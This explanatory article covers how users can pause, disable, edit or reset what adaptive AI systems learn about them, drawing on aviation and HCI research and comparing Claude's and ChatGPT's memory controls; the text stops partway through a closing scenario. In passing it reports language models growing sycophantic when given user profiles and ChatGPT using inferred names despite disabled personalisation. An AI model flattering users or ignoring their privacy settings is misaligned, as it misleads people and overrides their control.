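# User control over adaptive AI behaviour: pausing, disabling and editing what a system changes for you

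## What an adaptive system does and which parts a user can control

An adaptive system is a machine or program that changes its own behaviour to fit the user, the task or the surroundings without needing an instruction each time. Examples include a navigation map that shows more detail in city streets than on the motorway, a phone that goes silent when its calendar shows a meeting, and a chat assistant that uses last month's conversations to answer today's question. User control means people can pause this behaviour (stop it temporarily while the system keeps what it has stored about them), disable it until they turn it back on, or edit the stored information and the rules that produce it.

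Much of the research comes from aviation and the military, where designers hoped to relieve overloaded pilots. In *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe the ideal as a computer assistant that, like a good human one, provides what people need before they ask. But any adaptive system works from an estimate of what someone needs, and that estimate can be wrong. The paper describes one such failure, in which a pilot with a failed engine needs the nearest landing sites but the display offers routine weather updates.

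An adaptive behaviour is one particular thing that a system changes on its own. A hypothetical chat assistant that someone uses every day, at work and at home, has four such behaviours. It remembers facts from earlier chats, such as a daughter's nut allergy, and uses them in later answers. It shortens its answers after the user has asked a few times for brief ones. It softens its tone when the user's messages sound upset. It also sends reminders about plans the user has mentioned.

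### The adaptation loop

*Adaptive Interfaces and Agents* (Jameson, 2007) splits the adaptive process into acquiring a model of the user and applying that model. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) uses three steps: monitoring, estimation and adaptation. Separating five steps helps locate a user's controls, because a person can intervene differently at each. The system collects data, updates its user model, reaches a trigger, selects and carries out a change, and finally ends the change.

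The data for a pilot may include heart rate, pupil size and the phase of flight. Amazon's recommendations, in Jameson's account, start from purchases, ratings and what customers say they already own. The imagined assistant has the text of the messages, their arrival times and perhaps a calendar. Users can exercise control at this point by withholding a source, for example by keeping one conversation out of the record. *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, by Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, lists five controls that earlier authors recommended for office software. One of these controls gives users sole control over the records of their behaviour.

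The system uses the data to build a user model, such as an assistant's memory, which contains whatever it has stored or inferred about the person. Some entries repeat what the user said (the allergy), while others are inferred by the software (a preference for short answers). If the system displays its entries, the user can correct them or do a reset, which erases everything so that adaptation starts again. Inferred entries are harder to control because the user never typed them and may not know they exist. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, reports that ChatGPT began addressing users by first names inferred from earlier interactions, including users who had disabled memory and personalisation.

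A stored fact changes nothing until a trigger fires. A trigger is the event or measurement that starts or ends an adaptive behaviour, and it is often a threshold. For a simulator study with 24 Army aviators, Vogl and colleagues scored the mental workload of 192 combinations of cockpit subtasks in advance. During a session, the software displayed the workload of the preceding 10 seconds and projected it 5 seconds ahead. When the score indicated overload or underload, an algorithm picked the subtask whose handover to the machine or back to the pilot was expected to help most. A user can control a trigger by moving the threshold or limiting when it applies, for example by allowing reminders only on weekdays or a softer tone only after several upset messages.

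Then the system selects a change and makes it. Two more items on the list that Oppermann and colleagues report apply here: notice before a change, and the power to accept, modify or reject what the system proposes. An override is the rejection or replacement of a single action while the system stays on. Jameson describes a prototype mail sorter, I-EMS, that predicts a folder for each incoming message and displays an explanation. The user clicks once to accept, or drags the message to another folder as in a program that makes no predictions, so a wrong guess takes very little effort to correct.

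Designers most easily forget the last step, which is ending the adaptation. Some adaptations have an ending built in. The Smart Menus that Microsoft introduced with Windows 2000 hid rarely used commands, brought a command into view once the user had selected it, and hid it again if the user stopped choosing it often enough. A softened tone has no obvious end point, because it is unclear how many calm messages it should take before the assistant speaks normally again. The user could stop the behaviour immediately or set a time limit beforehand.

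Feigh and colleagues note that earlier discussions dealt mainly with what engages an adaptation, and much less with how long it should last and what should end it. They considered this a serious omission because unanticipated autopilot disengagement had already caused aviation accidents. Vogl and colleagues still find that most studies examine when automation should act, and that guidance on designing the transitions remains underdeveloped. There is also less direct evidence than the number of papers suggests. For an earlier review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) retrieved 133 full-text articles and found only 13 that used an adaptive system. Most of the rest were literature reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers.

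A master switch can apply to all five steps. The first item on Oppermann and colleagues' list is that users should be able to turn adaptation on and off at every stage, for the whole system or for part of it. Granularity is how finely a design divides that control. A design can divide it by behaviour (tone, reminders) or by step of the loop, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, turning off the softened tone stops the assistant from acting on its estimate of the user's mood, but the software goes on scoring every message for distress unless the design also stops the earlier steps.

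### Four kinds of adaptation and five classes of trigger

Older accounts of adaptive systems focused on the transfer of tasks between person and machine. The framework of Feigh and colleagues is broader and uses four questions to describe what a system changes.

An adaptive system can change *who* performs a task. In one example, a collision-avoidance system takes over the flying when another aircraft is too close for a human to react in time. The system can also change *when* a task happens by altering its timing, priority or duration, as when airliners hold back minor warnings during take-off and landing. It can change *how* it interacts with the user, which covers screen layout, the choice between sight, sound and touch, the amount of interaction, and whether it presents information unprompted or only on request. Finally, it can change the quantity, level of detail and quality of *what*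 it shows.

When an adaptive system changes who does a task, responsibility and authority may not change with it. Feigh and colleagues distinguish between who does a task, who is responsible for the outcome, and who has the authority to change how the task is done. For example, an assistant may have the job of sending a reminder while its user is still responsible for the missed appointment. The human-factors literature uses the term "double bind" for having responsibility without enough authority. On this view, an off switch gives some authority to the person who bears the consequences.

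The framework also sorts triggers into five classes:

- Operator: the user's own request, or a measurement of the user's state, such as workload or fatigue.
- System: the machine's current condition or mode. Some cars change their steering sensitivity at high speed.
- Environment: conditions or events outside, such as the ambient light that makes a hand-held display change its background.
- Task and mission: the stage that the work has reached. One program for roof designers adapts its criticism to whichever part of the roof the designer is drawing.
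- Time and place: a clock time, an interval or a location.

The four behaviours of the imagined assistant fall into the framework roughly as follows.

| Adaptive behaviour | Kind of change | Likely trigger | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using remembered facts | What: content added to an answer | Task: the topic matches a stored fact | The fact expires or the user deletes it |
| Shortening answers | What: quantity and detail | Operator: a preference inferred from past requests | New signs that the user wants more |
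| Softening the tone | How: the manner of the exchange | Operator: an estimate of mood | The estimate returns to normal |
| Sending reminders | When: timing and priority of tasks | Time or place | The user finishes the task or the date passes |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Storing the allergy updates the user model and becomes an adaptation only when the fact changes an answer, so a user might want to control these two parts of "memory" separately. Reminders also shift the task of remembering from the user to the assistant. Feigh and colleagues expect such overlaps and give the example of a message scheduler for soldiers under heavy workload. It takes over sorting the messages, changes their order and makes soldiers fetch them instead of delivering each one automatically.

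Changes in tone are the hardest to classify. In the framework, a change in interaction leaves the information largely the same, as when an assistant phrases bad news more gently. If the assistant omits the bad news, it also changes the content, and the user gets no sign that anything is missing. Feigh and colleagues suspect that designers have actively avoided changing interaction style because operators form a mental picture of how a machine behaves, and inconsistency disrupts it. Conversational assistants can change their style with little effort.

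### Adaptive and adaptable systems

An adaptable system changes only when its user alters certain parameters, while an adaptive system changes itself based on assumptions about what the user needs. Oppermann and colleagues take this distinction from a 1994 book chapter by Reinhard Oppermann, a German researcher in human–computer interaction. A setting labelled "always answer briefly" makes an assistant adaptable in that respect, whereas an assistant that infers the preference from past requests and acts on it is adaptive.

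Oppermann and colleagues divide the range between the two into five positions. In the first, the system makes changes and the user has no control. In the second, the system still initiates changes but announces them beforehand. In the third, it suggests adaptations and the user selects among them. In the fourth, the user decides what to change and the system supplies the tools and carries out the changes. In the fifth, the user initiates everything. In another paper that year, *Adaptively supported adaptability*, Oppermann (1994) argued for the middle ground after testing successive versions of an adaptive spreadsheet. People accepted adaptations when they could control the timing and content, but found it too demanding to make every adaptation themselves.

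Not everyone separates adaptable systems from adaptive ones. Feigh and colleagues treat them together because they count a user's own request as one kind of trigger, although they also define an adaptive system as one with the authority to initiate changes. The distinction is still used, however. For example, *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, codes who holds authority over a change because experiments have found that this affects how people work.

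The 2024 review by Vogl and colleagues adds a third term, static automation, for systems whose division of labour stays fixed. An ordinary autopilot is static in this sense even though the pilot can switch it on and off, so having a switch does not determine a system's type. An adaptive assistant with a pause button is still adaptive when it isn't paused, and a system can meet a demand for user control while still taking the initiative most of the time.

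### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

When people can switch help off, some will switch off help that would have benefited them. The vocabulary for this comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people work with automation. They defined automation as a machine carrying out a function that a human previously carried out. O'Hara and Higgins explain in *Adaptive Automation* (2020) that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later dropped the reference to humans because modern systems perform functions that designers never expected a person to perform. The broader definition suits an AI assistant that can search years of conversation in a moment.

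Parasuraman and Riley distinguish four terms:

- Use is the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation.
- Misuse is overreliance on it, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or decide badly.
- Disuse is neglect or underuse of it, commonly after false alarms.
- Abuse is the conduct of designers and managers who automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

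Turning a system off thus counts as use, but it can also be disuse, depending on what the person gives up. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines disuse as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would maximise gains or minimise losses, and misuse as relying on it when ignoring it would do so. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) presents the same idea as a two-by-two table, in which distrusting a machine that outperforms manual work produces disuse and trusting one that does worse produces misuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the concept of over-reliance beyond human operators, to a language model that uses a software-checking tool.

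Dzindolet and colleagues also show how to measure misuse and disuse. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present after seeing a computer aid's verdict. The researchers defined misuse as the probability that a student erred when the aid was wrong (0.27), and disuse as the probability that a student erred when the aid was right (0.13). Misuse was therefore more common under those conditions.

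That measure needs a right answer, which adaptive behaviours do not always have. For reminders, one could count missed appointments with the feature on and off. A softened tone has no comparable count, and a user who finds it patronising is the best available judge of whether it helps. Someone who disables memory to keep a medical matter private will get less useful answers, and an observer who considers only the quality of answers would call that disuse. But the choice may be rational if privacy counts among the gains and losses, as the definition in Dzindolet and colleagues allows.

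## Why users should be able to switch adaptation off

If some people lose useful help when they switch an adaptive behaviour off, designers need a good reason to offer the switch. There are four main arguments for it, apart from legal duties and the claim that people accept adaptation more readily when they control it. Users can often tell when a system has guessed wrongly about them. They may not want a system that studies them to also influence them. They need an interface to stay the same long enough for them to learn it. And they should be able to direct a system if they are accountable for its results.

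*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from debates about user control at two conferences in 1997 between the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", in which people act on visible objects and see immediate, reversible results. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests and then act on their own initiative. One of her examples, Letizia, tracked which web pages a person read and searched ahead for linked pages that matched their interests. Maes argued that people would have to delegate because the web was too large and changeable to manage by hand and most new users had no training. But she also said that users "must never feel out of control", so the dispute was mainly about how much to delegate.

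### Error

When an adaptive system makes a wrong inference about a user, the user often notices first because they have information the system lacks. The system may keep applying that inference to every new case, so the user needs a way to stop it.

The claim that systems guess wrongly is well supported. Jameson warns that the methods for building and applying user models do not generally ensure high accuracy. The problem persists with language models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 students in the United States and had two models describe each student's political views. The students found the description reasonably accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. The remaining cases were not all mistakes, since the models sometimes declined to guess.

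The claim that users know better than the system is easier to dispute. It is probably wrong in Jameson's example of the key repeat delay, which is how long someone must hold a key down before the computer starts repeating it. Some people need a long delay because they tend to press keys for longer than they intend. They may not know which setting suits them, and the best one can change from day to day. IBM researchers built software that worked out the delay from a person's typing and adjusted it cautiously, and their tests found no sign that this made the keyboard unpredictable.

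Rejecting a setting takes less knowledge than choosing one. Someone who could not specify the right keyboard delay in milliseconds can still notice that the keyboard has begun to repeat letters, and switch the adaptation off. An off switch is less useful for errors the user cannot see. If a filter hides an important message, the switch helps only if the user thinks to compare the results with and without the filter.

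The harm a mistake can do matters too. Maes deliberately worked on problems where an error, such as suggesting a dull web page, would do little harm. When an audience member pointed out that users also make mistakes, and asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict an automatic system are likely to disengage it in an emergency, even when it could help them. The argument from error is therefore strongest for everyday matters of taste and circumstance, and weaker where a person has only seconds to judge a machine.

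### Autonomy

A system that learns about people selects what they read and how it is worded, which can change what they believe, want or disclose. People cannot easily judge this influence when they cannot see it. If they are entitled to withdraw from influences they would reject on reflection, they need a way to turn the adaptation off.

This argument starts from a factual claim, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tested part of it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and had them discuss their relationships with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot kept nothing between sessions, a second received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations, and a third received a profile that a language model had written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality.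 The analysis covers the 992 people who finished.

The table gives the difference between each personalised group and the group without personalisation, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| How personalised the chatbot seemed | 0.67* | 0.79* |
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.03 | 0.08 |
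| Accepting impossible suggestions from an AI | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Overall self-disclosure, as reported | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Regret about sharing or about decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Willingness to take the advice, first session | −0.35* | −0.41* |

People noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference to most of what the researchers measured. Closeness rose by about 0.19 standard deviations per session in all three groups. The chatbot's perceived competence and usefulness also rose in all three. Daily use seems to have caused these increases, with or without personalisation.

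There were some exceptions. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details in the transcripts rose faster in the memory group. It averaged 3.34 over the study, against 3.04 without personalisation, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.052). If the difference is real, people told the chatbot more without feeling that they had, which is the kind of unnoticed influence the argument is about. The memory group also accepted slightly more plausible suggestions from an AI in a final task (0.17), but this result was exploratory. One result went the other way. Comfort with asking human experts for advice fell in the memory group and the group without personalisation but held up in the survey group, which ended 0.29 standard deviations above the group without personalisation.

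These results are the best objection to the autonomy argument. If repeated use changes people and personalisation adds almost nothing, switching off personalisation leaves most of the influence in place. However, the trial lasted five days, the researchers set the topics, and each group ended with about 330 people instead of the 380 planned to detect effects of 0.30. The trial could have missed small or slow effects.

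The trial also measured changes in people, whereas other researchers have looked for changes in the answers people receive. Their main concern is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter its user. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory in assistants, uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where stored beliefs or traits sway an answer that should not depend on them.

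Jain and colleagues took ten Reddit disputes in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They gave rewritten versions to five models and counted the answers that didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The rate rose by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. The sample of students was small, but the increases for Gemini and Claude were very large.

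*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, used invented users. It gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement and counted only unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Length alone does not explain the increase, because a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Long conversations containing personal material raised it by 1.7 to 2.55 points even without a profile, so a user who deleted a profile but kept the chat history might still see some of the effect.

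The effect is real but uneven, and the small changes in some models suggest that developers can greatly reduce it. A switch that only withholds stored facts may leave part of the adaptation running. For the three models that memory profiles affected most, the students' raw chats raised agreement by only 2 to 12 points, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise matters more than the personal facts. This may also explain why DeepMind's memory group was already less willing to take advice after the first session, when the chatbot had instructions for personalising but no memories to use.

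Someone can reasonably refuse to be studied even if the studying turns out to be harmless, so the case for letting users switch adaptation off does not rest entirely on its average effects. A harder problem is that people whose preferences have already shifted may see no reason to switch it off. Akbulut and colleagues recommend that people be able to find and redact information they no longer endorse having shared, but this would help only those who have second thoughts.

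### Predictability

People become fast at using software by learning where things are and what each action does. Jameson notes that skilled users can work with little or no attention as long as the layout and behaviour stay essentially the same, and that even minor changes can make this automatic use impossible or error-prone. An adaptive system makes such changes in response to the user's behaviour. If the user is still learning, the user and the system each adjust to behaviour that the other has already changed.

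Benyon and Murray's *Applying user modelling to human-computer interaction design* calls this problem "hunting" and traces it to work from the 1980s. The system changes its response to suit the user just when the user has adapted to the old one, so the user has to learn the interface again. This could easily happen with the imagined chat assistant. Suppose its answers are too long, and the user gets into the habit of adding "in two sentences" to every question. The assistant then learns to shorten its answers, and the added phrase now makes them too short to be useful. The user starts asking for more detail, the assistant lengthens its answers, and the cycle begins again. Pausing the adaptation ends the cycle because only the user is then adjusting.

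Each unexpected change disrupts the user, even when it isn't part of a cycle. Shneiderman's *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* describes users who stop to see what has happened and become anxious because they may be unable to predict the next change or restore the previous state. It helps if the system asks permission first, but the question also interrupts the user.

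However, a fixed interface suits some people badly, and the usual remedy is to let them customise it. Benyon and Murray point out that customising means learning another set of functions, some of them close to programming. Occasional users would gain the most from a better fit but are the least likely to do that work. Switching off adaptation could leave them with an interface that they find difficult and will never adjust.

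Another objection is that adaptation doesn't have to disturb users. In the debate, Shneiderman conceded "half a point" to Maes on adaptation that happens "below the table". A car engine adjusts itself to temperature and fuel mixture while the accelerator works as it always has. A computer rearranges data on its disk, but users still find their files where they saved them. Users can predict what will happen without switching these adaptations off.

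Both objections limit the argument but do not refute it. Learning to use one switch is much less work than learning to customise a program, and people who like the adaptation can leave it on. Much of a chat assistant's adaptation is not hidden, since users see the length, tone and content of its answers. However, the evidence on hunting is thin. Benyon and Murray raise it as a design problem but do not measure how often it occurs. The keyboard software also suggests that slow, cautious adjustment can avoid it.

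### Responsibility

The last argument is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they cannot affect. Users are often held responsible for what an adaptive system does. For example, an employee is likely to be blamed for an email that an assistant made too blunt. Responsibility without authority puts users in a "double bind", so they need some power to direct the system, and at least the power to stop it.

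Of the four arguments, Shneiderman cared most about this one. He calls "the clear placement of responsibility for failures" a critical issue for designers and complains that promoters of agents usually avoid it. He says their designs rarely let people monitor the agent and give little attention to showing users the current user model.

Maes answered with the example of a car mechanic. Car owners do not know, or want to know, exactly how the mechanic will do the repair, so they give up control over the details to save time. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents but did not see the problem as specific to agents rather than common to software in general.

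The comparison with car repair is a better argument for an off switch than against one. Car owners can ignore the details of a repair because they choose the mechanic, say what needs fixing, and can refuse the work or take the car elsewhere. An adaptive system that starts by itself and cannot be stopped does not give users the same control.

A more troubling objection is that a switch can shift blame to the user, because a manufacturer can say that people who could have turned a behaviour off chose to leave it on. An incident at one of the debates illustrates the difficulty. Shneiderman had lent an autofocus camera to a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, who pointed it at the stage without knowing that it focused only on a narrow area in the centre. It focused on a poster in the background, and almost all the photographs were unusable. Shneiderman assigned some of the responsibility to himself for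 not explaining the camera, some to Wexelblat as its user, and perhaps some to the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback.

Wexelblat had full control over where the camera pointed, but nothing showed him what it was doing. A switch therefore makes users responsible only to the extent that they can tell what the system is adapting and what will happen if they turn it off. When they can't, most of the responsibility should stay with the designer.

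### How designers turned the arguments into requirements

Designers have written these arguments into several general requirements, most of which leave the details open. Jameson makes controllability a usability goal and defines it as how far users can "bring about or prevent particular actions or states" of the system if they want to. Controllability is separate from predictability. A user of Microsoft's Smart Menus could predict with certainty that choosing a hidden command would move it into the main menu, but could not prevent the move.

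Jameson treats controllability as a matter of degree and sets no minimum. A system that asks for approval of every action soon becomes a nuisance, and there is little point in asking people to approve things they do not understand or care about. Jameson's definition depends on what the user wants to do. People who do not know that a system is adapting to them have no wish to prevent it, so a designer cannot decide from the definition alone whether to inform them.

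The debate produced two requirements that both sides could accept. The first was that users should never feel out of control, but even a button that did nothing could make them feel in control for a while. The second, from Maes, was that users must be able to "bypass the agent". This lets people do the task themselves, but it doesn't settle whether the agent keeps monitoring them and learning in the meantime.

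Microsoft researchers later produced a more systematic list. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers into 18 guidelines. The researchers then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products, including email programs, voice assistants and music recommenders. Microsoft also publishes guidance in the same words on its website. Four of the guidelines directly concern switching adaptation off.

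| Guideline | Wording | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Support efficient dismissal | "Make it easy to dismiss or ignore undesired AI system services" | Whether a dismissed service stays away next time |
| Support efficient correction | "Make it easy to edit, refine, or recover" from the system's mistakes | Whether a correction also changes the user model |
| Update and adapt cautiously | "Limit disruptive changes" as the system learns or receives updates | Who decides what is disruptive, and whether users can refuse a change |
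| Provide global controls | "globally customize what the AI system monitors and how it behaves" | Whether "customize" includes turning something off, and how finely |

The guideline on correction mainly addresses the argument from error, and the guideline on cautious adaptation mainly addresses the argument from predictability. Global controls come closest to meeting the requirements of autonomy and responsibility, because they let users control what the system monitors as well as what it does.

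Practitioners' examples show how little a product must do to satisfy the guidelines' wording. One practitioner said a shopping site made dismissal easy because its recommendations sat low on the page and were easy to scroll past. The site met the guideline without offering any way to stop the recommendations or the tracking behind them. The example for correction was a voice assistant that let the user edit a reminder it had just created. The edit fixes only that reminder, and the assistant could make the same mistake the next day. One practitioner remarked that cautious adaptation was hard to assess in a single session.

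An early version of the guideline on global controls read "allow coarse controls". Several evaluators confused this with correcting a single mistake, so Amershi and colleagues added the word "global". They also folded in two separate recommendations, one on changing privacy permissions and one on offering a private mode. This shortened the list, but a product can now meet the guideline with one broad setting and no private mode. Even so, practitioners found many more violations of the guideline than applications, and Amershi and colleagues place it among those that are important but not yet widely implemented.

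## What pausing, disabling, editing and resetting each do

Microsoft's guidelines don't specify what must stop when a user turns something off, and users can't tell from a switch's label either. *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Anthropic's help page for its chat assistant Claude, describes a switch that lets the owner of a company account turn off memory for all members. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that this switch permanently deleted everyone's memory. By late November, the same switch worked as a pause instead of a reset. It kept the entries, and Claude could use them again if the owner turned memory back on.

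### Reading and updating the user model

Let *x* be the user's request, *m* the user model and *r* the assistant's reply. Each round of adaptation then has two steps:

- Reading: *r* = *f*(*x*, *m*). The assistant produces a reply from the request and the user model.
- Updating: *m*′ = *u*(*m*, *x*, *r*). It produces a new user model from the old one, the request and its own reply.

The assistant answers the next request with *m*′ instead of *m*. A new user starts with an empty model, *m*₀. Suppose someone asks the imagined assistant from earlier for a birthday cake recipe, and its memory includes the daughter's nut allergy. It replies with a recipe for a nut-free lemon cake, and the update records that the family has a lemon cake recipe. *r* appears in the second equation because the new entry comes partly from the assistant's own reply.

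A control can stop either step alone. If it stops only the reading, the reply becomes *f*(*x*, *m*₀), the reply a new user would get, but the system keeps learning. Users cannot tell this from a complete stop until they turn the reading back on and find that the assistant has learned from everything they said in the meantime. If a control stops only the updating, then *m*′ = *m*. Replies still fit the user, but the request does not change the model. This suits someone buying a present for a friend with very different tastes.

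Pausing stops the system from learning and from using what it has already learned (*m*), but keeps *m* for later. Disabling also stops the system from using *m*, but the term doesn't specify anything further. A designer who offers a "disable" switch has to decide whether the system keeps learning and whether it keeps *m*.

An edit can change the content of the user model, for example by correcting "nut allergy" to "peanut allergy". It can also change a rule, as when "Don't bring up my health when I ask about restaurants" changes *f* or "don't learn from my work chats" changes *u*. Editing the content leaves updating on, so the system may put back what the user removed. If someone deletes the entry "prefers short answers" but keeps asking for short answers, the entry will probably return, and only a change to *u* would keep it out.

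A reset replaces *m* with *m*₀. An undo replaces it with the model the system would have if a particular event had never happened.

| Operation | Reads the model? | Updates it? | Keeps it? | On resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reading only | No | Yes | Yes | Replies use everything learned in the meantime |
| Stop updating only | Yes | No | Yes | Learning continues from the old model |
| Pause | No | No | Yes | The old model returns |
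| Disable | No | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| Edit | Yes | Yes | Yes, with changes | Nothing stopped, but updates may reverse the edit |
| Reset | Yes, but it starts empty | Yes | No | Adaptation starts again from *m*₀ |
| Undo | Yes | Yes | Everything except the effects of one event | Adaptation continues as if the event had not happened |

The last three operations change the model without stopping adaptation. A product can combine one of them with an off switch, so that the system neither reads nor updates the model until the user turns adaptation back on.

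### The chat history

In the two equations, only the user model carries over from one chat to the next. ChatGPT and Claude also keep the chats themselves. An assistant can search this history, *h*, while preparing a reply, so that *r* = *f*(*x*, *m*, *h*), or build the user model from it, so that *m* = *g*(*h*).

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT came to build its memory from chat history. When memory launched in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that combines information from many past chats into a current picture of the user. In June 2026, it began releasing a memory system built on a more capable version of this process.

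A stored chat history, *h*, can weaken both a pause and a reset. During a pause, the system may stop both updating the user model, *m*, and reading it, but *h* still contains the chats from that time. When the user ends the pause, the system can leave those chats out for good or learn from them. If it learns from all of them, *m* ends up roughly as it would have been if learning had never stopped. Similarly, a system that erases *m* in a reset but keeps *h* can rebuild much of *m*.

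### The account settings in Claude and ChatGPT

These rules are current as of late November 2026 for Claude and late October for ChatGPT. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, lists no change to ChatGPT's memory controls between late October and 2 December.

A person who turns Claude's memory off must choose between two options, which closely match the definitions of pause and reset. "Pause memory" keeps the existing entries but stops Claude from using or adding to them. Claude never adds chats held during the pause to its memory, even after the user turns memory back on. "Reset memory" permanently deletes every entry, including the separate memories of projects, which are workspaces for related chats.

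Anthropic lets Claude users delete single entries while memory is on, so someone who has paused memory may have to resume it before deleting one. If a company limits how long it keeps chats, old entries can still expire during the pause. Searching past chats has a separate switch, which is on by default on paid plans and lets Claude look through old conversations when the user asks about them.

Claude does not store information about sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user turns on a setting. If the user later turns that setting off, Claude deletes the sensitive entries it has saved, whereas the main switch lets the user choose whether to keep or erase saved entries.

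ChatGPT's main memory switch works differently. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, turning memory off does not delete past chats, and if the user turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in the history. Users who want to be sure that chats from the pause stay out of memory therefore have to delete them.

The closest option to a reset is "Delete and turn off memory", which deletes the remembered information shown in ChatGPT's memory summary and then turns memory off. OpenAI notes that the summary is a high-level view that may omit details, so deleting what it shows may not delete everything ChatGPT has remembered. The chats stay in the history, and if the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may relearn from them much of what the user deleted.

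Some accounts have two older switches. One covers saved memories, which are separate notes that the user asked for or that ChatGPT chose to keep. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, turning this switch off doesn't delete those notes. The other covers information drawn from past chats, and turning it off schedules that information for deletion within 30 days. Turning off the first switch also turns off the second, so a single click can keep the notes but start the deletion of the information from past chats.

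### Editing what the assistant remembers

Claude lists its memory by topic, and users can open, change or delete each topic. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, users make changes by telling Claude what to change instead of typing over the text. Claude could misunderstand the request when it rewrites the entry, so it is worth rereading afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which the user corrects once for all later conversations.

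ChatGPT users can type a correction into the memory summary or highlight the text they want to correct. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which changes how ChatGPT replies but leaves the information in the original chat, file or email. OpenAI says only that this option "reduces future references", so the subject may still come up. The option suits someone who is tired of hearing about an old hobby, but is a poor choice for someone who wants a fact deleted.

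To delete a fact from ChatGPT, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat that first contained the fact, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

### Settings for a single chat

Both products have modes that change the memory and history rules for one conversation, and people usually have to choose one before sending the first message. The modes differ in whether the chat reads memory, whether it adds to memory, and whether it stays in the history.

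| Mode | Reads memory? | Adds to memory? | Stays in the history? | What can happen later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: memory off for one chat | No | No | Yes | Claude can find the chat by searching |
| Claude: incognito chat | No | No | No | The user cannot turn it into a regular chat |
| ChatGPT: temporary chat, "Unpersonalized" | No | No | No | If the user saves it, it can feed memory |
| ChatGPT: temporary chat, "Personalized" | Yes | No | No | If the user saves it, it can feed memory |
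| ChatGPT: locked chat | Yes | Not from messages sent while locked | Yes, but out of sight | After a permanent unlock, the whole chat can feed memory |

A personalised temporary chat stops ChatGPT from updating its memories of the user but still lets it use them. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that until 27 August 2026, ChatGPT had no information about the user in a temporary chat. The word "temporary" now describes only what happens to the chat afterwards, so people can't tell from it whether ChatGPT is using their memories. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one that follows the account's memory setting, even if it began without personalisation.

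Claude's incognito chats cannot become regular chats. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Claude can still see the preferences and writing styles in the user's profile during these chats. By contrast, ChatGPT's unpersonalised mode ignores custom instructions, its equivalent setting. Both companies may keep a copy of these chats for up to 30 days by default. ChatGPT's safety features may still use some earlier context in rare cases.

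OpenAI introduced locked chats on 20 October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users open them with a PIN or the device's own lock, which is mainly meant to hide conversations from other people who use the account. Locking a chat does not remove what ChatGPT had already remembered from it, and the chat can still use the user's regular memory.

### From Monday to Saturday

Suppose someone has used an assistant for months with memory on. On Monday they switch memory off for the whole account. On Tuesday they discuss an illness in an ordinary chat and leave the chat in their history. On Friday they switch memory back on, and on Saturday they ask for help planning a weekend away.

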